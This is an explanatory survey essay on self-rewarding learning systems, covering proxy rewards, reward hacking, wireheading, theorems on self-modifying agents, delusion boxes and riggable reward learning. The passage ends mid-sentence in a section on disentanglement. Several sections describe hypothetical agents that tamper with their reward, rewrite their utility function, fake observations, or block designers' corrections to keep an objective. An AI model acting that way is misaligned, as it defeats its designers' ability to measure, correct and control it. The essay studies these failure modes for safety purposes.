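# Why success is hard to define for learning systems that set their own rewards

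## What it means for a learning system to set its own reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts itself so that whatever led to a high reward becomes more likely. It chooses its actions using a rule called the *policy*, which is now usually a neural network. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and after many games have a policy that wins most of them. Developers also use this method to help train the language models behind chatbots, where the action is a written answer and the reward is a score for that answer.

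Since a good move can take a long time to pay off, training aims at the total of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor no greater than 1, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the ways events could turn out. Nothing in this formula refers to what the designers wanted. It contains only the reward.

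The *success criterion* is the standard by which the designers, not the system, judge whether it did what they built it to do. In chess, a reward for winning nearly matches this criterion, because the designers want the program to win and the rules determine who won. If the designers instead reward the program for capturing pieces, because they think strong players capture a lot, it may learn to take pieces and lose the game. The reward for captures is a *proxy reward*, one that stands in for the success criterion but may not match it.

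Most of the work that people want from a language model has no final score like a chess result, so developers use proxies as a matter of course. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the ways this goes wrong, write $r^*(x,y)$ for the true objective, given a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the proxy. The *proxy gap* is the difference,

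$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y).$$

Developers can compute $\tilde r$ for any answer, but not $r^*$, which they would have trained on if they could. So they generally do not know the gap between the two.

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), at Google DeepMind, describe a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who never sees the task, only a signal translated from it. The reward hypothesis, a well-known conjecture, holds that any goal can be expressed as a single number to maximise. Even if that is right, it implies only that a suitable signal exists, and Alice still has to find it. When a system sets its own reward, Bob does part of the translation from task to signal.

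How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* uses Sorg's distinction between a reward that defines the task and one that helps the agent learn a task defined some other way. A curiosity bonus added to a reward for winning is the second kind. Without the reward for winning, the same bonus is the agent's only definition of the task.

### Four ways to do it

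Textbooks place the computation of the reward outside the agent because the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) instead describes an external environment, in which the agent acts, and an internal one, inside the agent, where a component called the critic computes the reward. Whether the policy can alter the critic matters more than where the critic is located, since the two can run on the same chip without the policy being able to change the critic. The designs below differ in how much control the policy has over the reward and how much people decide beforehand.

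The oldest approach gives the agent a built-in drive, such as curiosity. A curious agent predicts what it will observe next, and its reward at each step is the size of its error, so the reward is high in unfamiliar places and disappears as they become familiar. Belikov (2026) reviews a family of such drives in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*. One of them, empowerment, measures how much the agent's choice of action determines what happens next. In the middle of a small grid, where four moves lead to four different squares, empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. People still choose the drive, its formula, the agent's environment and what the agent can sense, but they don't choose the resulting behaviour. Belikov points out that an agent driven by empowerment could simply stay in a small area from which it can reach many states.

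Other agents pick their own goals. Researchers call them *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". A simulated robot arm that has once knocked one block onto another might adopt "three blocks in a stack" as its next goal, and reward itself when its sensors detect the stack. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) write that an agent that decided what to do entirely on its own "would be useless, perhaps even dangerous". They propose that people influence how the agent represents goals, which limits what it can aim at, and how it selects among them. People would do this by teaching the agent, much as a parent steers a child's play.

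A language model can also score its own outputs. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which the model answers an instruction, then judges its own answers in response to a second prompt, and those judgments supply the reward. This is *self-rewarding* in the strict sense. People still write the judging prompt and provide a small set of human-written data, which gives the model a basic ability to follow instructions and evaluate answers (*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*, 2025). Related methods skip the judging step and reward the model for being confident or for giving the same answer repeatedly. In all of these methods, the model can affect its reward very directly. A model that grades itself can increase its reward just by writing a higher grade, while a curious agent has to explore its environment to find something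 that surprises it.

Finally, the reward function can change while the system runs. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) sketch a mild version. A user asks an assistant to improve their fitness, and a neural network turns that request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and step counts. The user later says how satisfied they are, and the network revises the formula. People fix the top-level feedback, which is the user's satisfaction, and the system constructs the formula. In the extreme version, people don't control that feedback either. An agent with write access to its own code could replace the line that computes the reward with one that returns a large constant. People would have fixed only the initial reward function and, by design or by oversight, which files the agent could reach.

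The word "intrinsic" has two slightly different meanings in this literature. For Belikov, an *intrinsic reward* is one that the agent can compute from what it observes during its lifetime, which includes new information about the world. For He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), who study language models in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, it is a reward that the model generates from its own probabilities or repeated answers, without any new information from outside. From here on, "intrinsic" covers both and means a reward computed from the system's own state or outputs. An *external reward* comes from something the system does not control, such as a person, a test suite or a program that checks proofs. The difference between the two intrinsic rewards still matters, because an agent that keeps observing the world has at least some chance of finding out that it was wrong.

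### Why researchers build them

One reason to let a learning system set its own reward is that it costs less than paying people. The usual way to train a chatbot on human judgement is to show people two answers and record which they prefer. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such comparison costs about $1.30 in labour, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. When one language model writes the conversation and another picks the better answer, the cost is about 1 cent for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. For helpfulness, a thousand dollars buys 769 human examples or nearly 100,000 synthetic ones. At every budget where they trained on both, the synthetic data did as well or better. Human data came out ahead only at $13,000, on one of the two tasks and for two of the three models.

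That is evidence about price, and only indirectly about self-rewarding, because the judge was a separate model from the one in training. Banerjee and colleagues also used a third language model to decide which answers were better. They checked it against two human annotators, both co-authors of the paper, on 50 comparisons per task. The model agreed with each annotator between 66 and 78 per cent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other on 80 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons and 60 per cent of the summaries. The model therefore agreed with a person about as often as another person did. This is somewhat reassuring, though the low agreement between annotators on summaries means that the human standard there is itself rather loose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also warns that strong models used as judges tend to prefer long answers and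 answers that resemble their own.

The other motive, which would remain even if human labels cost nothing, is that people may be unable to judge work beyond their own ability. According to He and colleagues, reliable *ground truth*, the correct answer or true outcome known independently of the system, becomes harder to obtain as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields. Yuan and colleagues start from the same worry, that human feedback may limit a model to the skill level of the people who give it. Silver and Sutton make the strongest claim, that an agent cannot discover strategies an expert undervalues if its reward is the expert's opinion of a plan before anyone has tried it.

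This argument is a persuasive reason to stop relying on people's opinions, but not yet a reason to rely on the system's opinions instead, which Silver and Sutton do not recommend. They want rewards grounded in consequences, such as exam results or the measured strength of a material. Their leading example, DeepMind's AlphaProof, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more, working throughout with a formal proving system that was separate from it. Silver is now a cofounder of Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up valued at $5 billion. It hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Games also have an external standard, because their rules determine who won. Success is harder to define for tasks that have no such standard.

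### A translator that marks its own work

Suppose a company builds a program to translate English documents into Polish. The program picks texts from a large archive, translates them and gives each translation a mark, and training makes whatever earned high marks more likely. Nobody at the company reads Polish. After a month the average mark has risen from 6 to 9.

If a translation program's average mark for its own work rises from 6 to 9, its translations may have improved, but the texts may also have become easier. A program that has always given itself 9 for weather reports and 3 for contracts will average 6 on an even mixture and 9 on weather reports alone, even if it translates no better than before. The marking may also have become more lenient. The same network translates and marks, so an adjustment can raise the marks either by making it get case endings right or by making it overlook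 wrong ones. Or the scale may have changed, since 6 out of 10 is equivalent to 9 out of 15.

All four explanations fit the same two numbers, so we can't tell from the marks alone which is true. Several could be true at once, and the translations could even improve while the average mark falls, because the marker has become stricter.

The company could rule out easier texts as an explanation by testing the program on the same hundred documents every week. It could also rule out leniency and changes of scale by keeping a copy of the marker from the first day and having that copy mark both the old translations and the new ones. But the program may still have found out what the old marker likes, such as long formal sentences, and now produce plenty of them. To exclude that, someone has to read the Polish. The company hoped to avoid paying for this, and the check isn't possible at all for work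 that no person can judge.

Two terms describe what may have gone wrong. *Reward hacking* is raising the proxy reward without meeting the success criterion, as in the switch to weather reports. *Wireheading* is reward hacking by interfering with how the reward is measured or computed. The lenient marker and the stretched scale are both examples of wireheading if training produced them because they raised the reward. Neither term implies a plan to cheat, because training can produce both behaviors just by strengthening whatever came before a high reward.

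The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments in the 1950s. Africa and Ting (2025) recount in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking natural rewards like food. They think it matters whether a system is wireheading or engaging in ordinary reward hacking, because the remedies differ. Ordinary reward hacking calls for a better description of the task. That doesn't help against wireheading, which designers have to prevent by building the system so that it cannot manipulate its own reward.

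The distinction between ordinary reward hacking and tampering with the reward is not always clear in practice. Africa and Ting's example of ordinary reward hacking is a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. But Wang and colleagues put tricks with camera angles in the same class as tampering with the reward. Definitions of reward hacking also differ in how much damage they require. A stricter one, which Wang and colleagues take from Skalse and colleagues, requires true performance to get worse as the proxy improves. The weather reports would not qualify, because the program translates contracts as badly as before.

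An external reward does not guarantee success either. Human markers also become lenient, and Wang and colleagues argue that every evaluator, whether a person, a model or a set of automatic tests, leaves out part of what people care about. But an outside marker does not normally change every time the translator does. In a self-rewarding system, one round of training can alter both the work and the standard for judging it, which makes it hard to compare this month's marks with last month's. Designers could freeze the marker to keep the standard fixed, but they would lose what makes the method attractive. Yuan and colleagues object to frozen judges because such judges cannot improve along with the model.

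Evidence on how serious this problem is comes from proofs, controlled experiments and observations of running systems. A proof can show that no amount of a certain kind of data will distinguish between the competing explanations, or that a certain kind of agent will prefer to tamper with its reward, but it applies only where its assumptions hold, and real systems may not satisfy them. In an experiment, researchers can withhold the correct answers during training, then use them to check when reward and performance diverged. This requires tasks with known answers, and often involves small models, while the worry is greatest for tasks where nobody has the answers. Observations of running systems come closest to the conditions people care about, but there is seldom an otherwise identical system with a different source of reward to compare against, so it is easier to show that something went wrong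 than to show why.

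## Proofs about agents that can change or influence their own objective

An agent that can rewrite its own code could replace its objective with one that any behaviour satisfies. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that, for three kinds of idealised agent, whether the agent has a reason to do so depends on how it values the future.

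Their agent acts, receives an observation, and acts again. It has beliefs about which observations will follow from its actions, and a *utility function*, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each possible history of actions and observations. Reward is a special case, in which the utility of a history is simply the latest reward. The agent chooses its actions to maximise the expected discounted sum of utilities. In the standard model those actions affect only the outside world, but Everitt and colleagues give each action a second part:

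$$a_t = (\check a_t,\; u_{t+1}).$$

Here $\check a_t$ is the agent's action in the world at step $t$, and $u_{t+1}$ is the utility function it will have at the next step. An agent that doesn't modify itself chooses $u_{t+1} = u_t$. In a variant of the model, the agent picks its next policy directly, and most of the results are the same.

Everitt and colleagues deliberately give the agent in their model more freedom than a real system could have. It can make any change to itself at any moment, without penalty. If an agent with unlimited freedom to change itself has no reason to do so, an agent with less freedom has no reason either.

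### The chess agent

One example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It sends moves such as "Knight F3" and receives the new position and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether anyone has just won. The agent's utility is this reward. But the agent discovers a bug in the interface that lets it send a command to make its utility function always return 1.

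Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$, so a utility of 1 at every future step adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Suppose also that the agent's ordinary play earns an average of 0.5 per step, or 5 in total. After the command, the agent would have no reason to prefer good moves to bad ones, so assume its play would earn only 0.1 per step by the original standard, or 1 in total. Three agents that value the future differently would compare the options as follows.

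| Agent | Utility function that judges later steps | Policy the agent expects to follow later | Value of playing on | Value of sending the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have then | 5 | 1 |

The *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, so it sends the command. Theorem 14 of Everitt and colleagues establishes that no other plan can beat this one. For any policy $\pi$ and any history $h$,

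$$V^{\text{he},\pi}(h) \;\le\; V^{\text{he},\pi'}(h) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

where $V^{\text{he}}$ is the value of the future as the hedonistic agent computes it and $\pi'$ is a policy that installs the constant utility function at every step. Once the agent has done this, its chess no longer matters to it. In the worst case it acts only to stay in operation and to stop anyone from restoring the old function. It might instead be indifferent to being switched off, and Everitt and colleagues leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

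An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts its own later moves as if it could not change. It therefore expects to go on playing chess as before even if it sends the command. Theorem 15 concerns two policies, $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$, that differ only in the change they make to the agent after history $h$. The ignorant agent values them equally:

$$V^{\text{ig},\tilde\pi}(h) = V^{\text{ig},\pi}(h).$$

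The agent therefore has no motive either to send the command or to avoid sending it, and might ruin itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues think this typically happens when designers assume that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself.

The *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that a changed version of itself would choose different moves. It sees that the command would lead to bad chess, and bad chess is worth little by the standard it has now. Theorem 16 is about an agent whose first policy, $\pi_1$, is optimal by this way of valuing the future. At every history $h$ that the agent actually reaches,

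$$Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h, \pi_t(h)\big) = Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h, \pi_1(h)\big),$$

where $Q_1^{\text{re}}(h,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ after $h$, judged by the original utility function. Whatever policy $\pi_t$ the agent has given itself by step $t$, its choice is worth exactly as much as the choice the original policy would have made. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to compute faster, but only into something that acts equally well by the original standard. The proof works one step at a time. A new policy that would choose worse after some possible observation has a lower expected value than the old one, so an agent that chooses optimally does not install it.

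Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent performs well, because it maximises the quantity they use to measure performance. The theorem adds that none of the agent's later versions drift away from that quantity. The argument depends on both features of the realistic agent. The agent judges outcomes by its present utility function, so switching to one that gives higher scores adds nothing to the total. It also foresees how it would behave after the switch, so it takes into account any resulting loss by its present standard.

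### Why a bad objective lasts as long as a good one

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued, without mathematics, that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it. The three theorems show that this holds only for an agent that foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) had already proved a weaker result, that an agent which changes its policy only for a strict improvement never changes it. Theorem 16 drops this condition and holds however the agent breaks ties. This is more useful for safety, because a designer wants to know that every optimal agent will behave, not just that one could.

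The proof holds whatever the utility function rewards. Suppose the designers had rewarded the chess program for capturing pieces, then noticed that it was losing games and tried to make it play for wins instead. A realistic agent would judge its future with and without the correction by the number of pieces captured. A version that plays to win captures fewer, so the agent has a reason to block the correction. Everitt and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their design. They also point out that a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short term.

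*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the principle that an agent should judge its plans by its current reward function to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that follows this principle gathers rocks while avoiding its user and the stored parameters of its reward function, to keep that function from changing.

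One proposed remedy is to make the agent indifferent to certain changes to its objective. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that maximises one utility function until an agreed event and a different one afterwards, and that gains nothing by hastening or preventing the event. Its designers could then correct it, but they would have to specify in advance which events count as legitimate corrections, so that the agent doesn't accept a new objective from just anyone.

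### Agents that delude themselves

The chess agent could also keep its utility function and alter the chessboard program to report a win after every move. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 16 does not rule this out. If the agent's utility is the reward it receives, even a realistic agent values a false reward as much as a real one.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau modelled an agent with a *delusion box*, a device between the environment and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent can program the box to change its observation into any other. They asked which of four kinds of agent would use the box.

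A reward-maximising agent programs the box to show it a reward of 1 forever. Ring and Orseau work out how confident the agent has to be that the box exists before it will use it. If $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box, it will use the box once its probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, if not sooner. For an agent that expects to earn 0.5 per step without the box, this threshold is two thirds. An agent with a goal that it checks through its observations uses the box to show itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. An agent whose utility comes from predicting its observations correctly uses the box to make them trivially predictable. These last two agents have to replace everything they observe, so they can no longer see the world, while the reward-maximiser can fake only its reward and still observe the rest.

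Only the *knowledge-seeking* agent, which gains utility by ruling out possible explanations of its environment, avoids constant use of the box. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that the agent would already know whatever it put into the box, so it would learn nothing by looking at it. The 2011 agent could, however, mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. Orseau said that a new version, developed with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, did not have this defect.

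Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", not as theorems, but the reason for the pattern is fairly clear. An agent that controls what it sees can fake reward, success and correct prediction, but not new knowledge. This is little help to a designer who wants an agent to play chess well, because a knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to deceive itself about the board but also no particular reason to win.

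Self-delusion can also make an agent harder to control. In another version of the model, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. A reward-maximiser with a delusion box gets perfect reward as long as its code stays intact, so all it has left to do is protect that code. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case where the only possible change turns the agent into a useless program, and show that the reward-maximiser then behaves exactly like an agent built only to survive.

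Hibbard's answer is to define utility by the state of the world, as the agent's model represents it, rather than by what the agent observes. Hibbard compares this to caring about dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen. Their owner wants the dogs themselves to be well, and watching a film about happy dogs wouldn't satisfy that wish.

In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent observes a true-or-false value through a sensor and must predict the value at the next step. The value stays the same for four steps and is then drawn again at random. The agent scores 1 for each correct prediction and can overwrite its own sensor. If it leaves the sensor unchanged, it is certain to be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites the sensor, it has to guess and averages 0.5. The agent therefore has no reason to overwrite the sensor, since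 doing so does not change the value it must predict.

Hibbard offers two such examples and no general proof. In a fully predictable environment, the agent loses its incentive to keep looking once its model is accurate. The designers also have to describe what they want before they know what the agent's model will be like, and the description must then match something in that model. For example, Hibbard describes a utility of 1 "when John Smith is healthy", which works only if the agent can recognise both John Smith and health. If the description matches something the designers didn't intend, the agent will protect its view of that instead.

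### Agents that learn their objective as they act

Designers could let the agent learn its utility function instead of writing it themselves. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed *value learners*, which start out uncertain about their utility function and maximise whatever they come to believe it is. The designers supply only a rule for what counts as evidence about it. *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning*, a companion paper to the work on self-modification, similarly has the agent treat reward as evidence about its utility function. A constraint on the agent's actions, stated in terms of its own beliefs, removes the incentive to wirehead.

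A value learner can't judge everything by its present objective, as the realistic agent does, because it would then have no reason to learn. *Value learners and wireheading*, a forum post, gives the example of a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich. The person is equally likely to be at home or at work, and the drone can find out which for a small penalty. Its present objective gives both destinations equal weight, so by that objective finding out gains it nothing. It sees the benefit only if it judges each outcome by the objective it will have after learning where the person is. The hedonistic agent also judges the future by its future objective, but the value learner is safer because the rule by which evidence changes its objective stays fixed. It may still be able to choose what evidence it gets.

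Armstrong gives a deliberately silly example of this. An agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It assigns equal probability to cakes being good and to deaths being good, and it can ask which is true before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the deaths, with an expected value of $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. If it can't predict the answer, asking has an expected value of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$, because it will do whichever it is told is good, so it asks. But if it has already inferred from earlier evidence that the answer would be "cake", asking has a value of only 1, which is less than 1.5, so it causes the three deaths without asking.

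The flaw is that the agent can predict which way its objective will move and act to prevent it. A rational agent cannot do this with ordinary beliefs, because if it knows that evidence will persuade it of something, it should already be persuaded. Armstrong proposes the same requirement for objectives, under the name "conservation of expected ethics". For every candidate utility function $u$ and every action $a$,

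$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u \text{ is correct} \mid a)\big] = P(u \text{ is correct}).$$

An answer can change the agent's mind completely, but the agent must not be able to predict which way any action will change it. This condition is too weak. An agent that expects to hear "whichever is harder is the right one" doesn't know whether that favours cakes or deaths, so it meets the condition, but it still does better by not listening. The equation therefore has to hold given any further fact, such as which option is harder.

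### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned this into a general theory. They define a learning process as a rule that gives, for each complete history $h$, the probability of each reward function $R$. It is *riggable* if the agent can change, by its choice of policy, the average reward function that it expects to end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. In symbols, some rule $\eta$ that links environments $\mu$ to reward functions must satisfy

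$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The history enters the right-hand side only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

Suppose an agent doesn't know whether its objective is A or B. Objective A is easy and would give a reward of 10, while objective B is hard and would give a reward of 1. The agent asks one of two advisers and adopts whichever objective it hears. It knows that the first adviser always answers A and the second always answers B, so it asks the first and gets 10. This process is riggable, and hardly counts as learning, because the agent has picked its own objective.

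Now add a fee of 1 for consulting the first adviser, payable under either objective.

| Choice | Payoff if the objective is A | Payoff if the objective is B | Payoff by the objective the agent adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the first adviser | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the second adviser | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the first adviser is now worse whichever objective is correct. The agent does it anyway because it compares 9 with 1. It gives up reward with certainty to be judged by the easier standard, much like the translation program that raised its average mark by switching to weather reports. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this can happen with every riggable process, though sometimes only after its reward functions are suitably relabelled. No unriggable process leads an optimal agent to do this.

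Whether the process is riggable depends on what the agent believes about the advisers. If it believes that both know the truth and so always give the same answer, asking either one only reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If it believes that each answers A or B by an independent coin toss, its choice of adviser cannot make A more likely, so the process is unriggable. But when the two advisers would give different answers, that choice still determines the agent's objective.

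The gap between unriggable and uninfluenceable processes can matter. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it is supposed to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can reverse its reward so that it scores when the other side wins. The odds of being rewarded for a white win are still even, so the process is unriggable, but the agent gains by reversing the reward because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues show that the gap closes in one sense. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible environments, that gives the same reward function on average and so the same optimal behaviour. The chess agent would still try to lose, but its behaviour would also be optimal for an agent learning facts about some richer environment.

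Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by basing the reward on a hypothetical situation that the agent can't affect. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it can't change its objective by writing in the envelope.

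Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a grid of twelve squares, with simple agents trained by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. They ran each set-up 1,000 times. Each step lowered the score by 0.1, and an agent treated A and B as equally likely until it asked an adviser. When both advisers would have answered B, the ordinary agent learned to avoid them and collect the prize for A. It scored 4.9 by its own estimate, but its true score was −0.1. An agent that used the first adviser's hypothetical answer went straight to the prize for B and scored 0.9. When the advisers disagreed, the ordinary agent went to the first one to hear an answer it could already predict and scored 9.5, while the other agent scored 9.9.

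These scores confirm that the problem can arise without a perfect planner. They are weaker evidence for the remedy, because the experiment defines the first adviser's answer as correct, and in practice someone still has to decide whose answer defines success. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants an uninfluenceable one must decide a lot in advance, including what "asking" and "adviser" mean. Assistance games, in which a machine works for a person but is not told that person's objective, are meant to keep the person involved without giving the machine control over the objective.

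### How far the proofs reach

Most of these agents are ideal planners. Ring and Orseau base theirs on AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an optimal agent, which no computer can run. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* proposes an alternative, partly because AIXI tends to seize control of its reward, but the new algorithm is also intractable. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly how each action would change it, and Armstrong and colleagues assume that it knows all the relevant probabilities. A real system would have to learn these things, and might damage itself while learning them.

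Limited planning can also give an agent a reason to modify itself. *Value learners and wireheading* considers an agent that looks only $N$ steps ahead. At the next step it will again look $N$ steps ahead, so it will care about one step that it ignores now. The agent currently sees this as a change of objective, so it has a reason to make its next version look only $N-1$ steps ahead, then $N-2$, and so on. The same reasoning that leads a realistic agent to protect its objective leads this one to protect a crude approximation to it. One commenter compares the agent to a person who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan that falls due just after they end. In two years that person will worry about repayment, which spoils the plan, so the best plan includes a way to make sure they don't.

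*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) relaxes the assumption that an agent's policy changes only through deliberate choice. In its model, the state of the world can also alter the policy, as when an accident damages a robot's computer. Everitt and Hutter expect agents to come closer to ideal reasoning as they become more intelligent, which would make the proofs more relevant over time. But they warn against reading too much into results about ideal reasoners when the system is a neural network.

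That warning applies to systems that are still in training. The theorems are about an agent that compares futures and picks one, whereas training can make a translation program's marker more lenient without any such comparison. In Everitt and colleagues' model, Q-learning and similar methods do not count as self-modification, because the whole learning procedure is a single fixed policy. A proof that an ideal planner would leave its objective alone therefore does not show that training will. Africa and Ting's lemma on wireheading, proved for models that grade their own answers, is closer to the case of training.

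## Proofs that unlabelled data and proxy rewards do not settle what counts as success

The theorems on self-modification are about an agent that already has an objective. Several other proofs show that designers who would rather not write an objective can't always rely on a system to find one in unlabelled data, or on a rough proxy to be close enough.

Suppose a program has to sort the points 0, 1, 5, 6, 20 and 21 into groups without being told how many to make. It could return three groups, {0, 1}, {5, 6} and {20, 21}. It could also return two, {0, 1, 5, 6} and {20, 21}, because the gap between 6 and 20 is much larger than the gap between 1 and 5. The six numbers alone don't determine which grouping is better, since that depends on what the groups are for. If the points are houses along a road, three groups might suit a plan for shared driveways and two might suit a plan for bus stops.

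### Clustering, where there may be no right answer

Sorting unlabelled points into groups is called clustering. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, treated a clustering method as a function $f$ that takes the distances $d$ between all pairs of points and returns a grouping. He proposed three properties, or axioms, that such a function ought to have:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the grouping, so $f(\alpha d) = f(d)$. It shouldn't matter whether the distances are in miles or kilometres.
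- *Richness*: for every possible grouping, some set of distances leads the method to return it.
- *Consistency*: if points in the same group move closer together and points in different groups move further apart, the method returns the same grouping as before.

No method has all three properties, though each seems harmless. Suppose a method with all three returns three groups for the points above. By richness, there are other distances between the same six points for which it returns two groups, with 0, 1, 5 and 6 together. We then move 0 and 1 very close together, do the same to 5 and 6 and to 20 and 21, and leave a gap between the first two pairs. By consistency, the method still returns two groups. Next, we scale up all the distances until points in different pairs are at least 21 apart, which was the largest distance in the original layout. If the pairs were tight enough, their members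 are still less than 1 apart. By scale invariance, the method still returns two groups. But compared with the original layout, every pair is now tighter and every other distance is at least as large, so consistency requires three groups.

The same argument works for any two groupings where one subdivides the other. Across all possible datasets, a method with scale invariance and consistency can return at most one of the two-group and three-group answers, so its designer has ruled out at least one of them before seeing any data.

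Dropping any one axiom removes the conflict. Kleinberg shows this with single linkage, a standard method that joins the closest points first and continues until a stopping rule is met. His three stopping rules give the following results on the six points.

| Stopping rule | Axiom it gives up | Setting that gives three groups | Setting that gives two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when $k$ groups remain | Richness | $k = 3$ | $k = 2$ |
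| Join only points at most $r$ apart | Scale invariance | $r = 2$ | $r = 10$ |
| Join only points whose distance is at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest distance | Consistency | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ |

Under every rule, the user supplies the number that decides between two groups and three.

Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, replied that the impossibility comes largely from Kleinberg's formalism, not from clustering itself. The problem, they argue, is the consistency axiom: tightening the groups should not make a grouping worse, but it may make a different grouping better than the original. In their example, the data start with six good clusters. After a change that only tightens those clusters and spreads them apart, three clusters describe the data better, but a consistent method must still return six. They therefore apply the axioms to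 a measure that scores a given grouping. Consistency then requires only that the grouping's score doesn't get worse, and many measures satisfy all three axioms, plus a fourth that makes the names of the points irrelevant.

This removes the contradiction but still leaves a choice of measure. Two of their measures satisfy every axiom but disagree about how best to group the six points. *Relative margin* compares each point's distance from the centre of its own group with its distance from the next nearest centre. *Weakest link* divides the largest gap that one has to cross inside a group by the smallest gap between groups. Lower is better for both. Relative margin is lower for two groups than for three (0.143 against 0.154), while weakest link is lower for three (0.25 against 0.29). Ackerman and Ben-David acknowledge that there is no definition of clustering against which to check whether a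 set of axioms is complete.

A method could also avoid choosing a single grouping by returning a hierarchy, in which {0, 1} and {5, 6} sit inside {0, 1, 5, 6}. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) proved that hierarchical versions of Kleinberg's axioms are compatible. But uncountably many methods satisfy them, and many of these contradict each other. They all agree on groups that are far enough apart, so the data determine the groups in clear cases. Anyone who needs a single grouping still has to decide at which level to cut the hierarchy.

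### Hidden factors, where the right answer exists but the data don't reveal it

A graphics program might draw pictures of a ball from two settings, size and brightness. A neural network that sees only the pictures should learn to describe each one with two numbers, one for each setting. Researchers call this *disentanglement*. Unlike the houses along the road, each picture has a true description, which is the settings that produced it.

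Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that pictures alone cannot lead to it. Let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ be two or more independent factors. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although every component of $f(z)$ depends on every component of $z$. The easiest case has two factors that each follow a standard bell curve. Define

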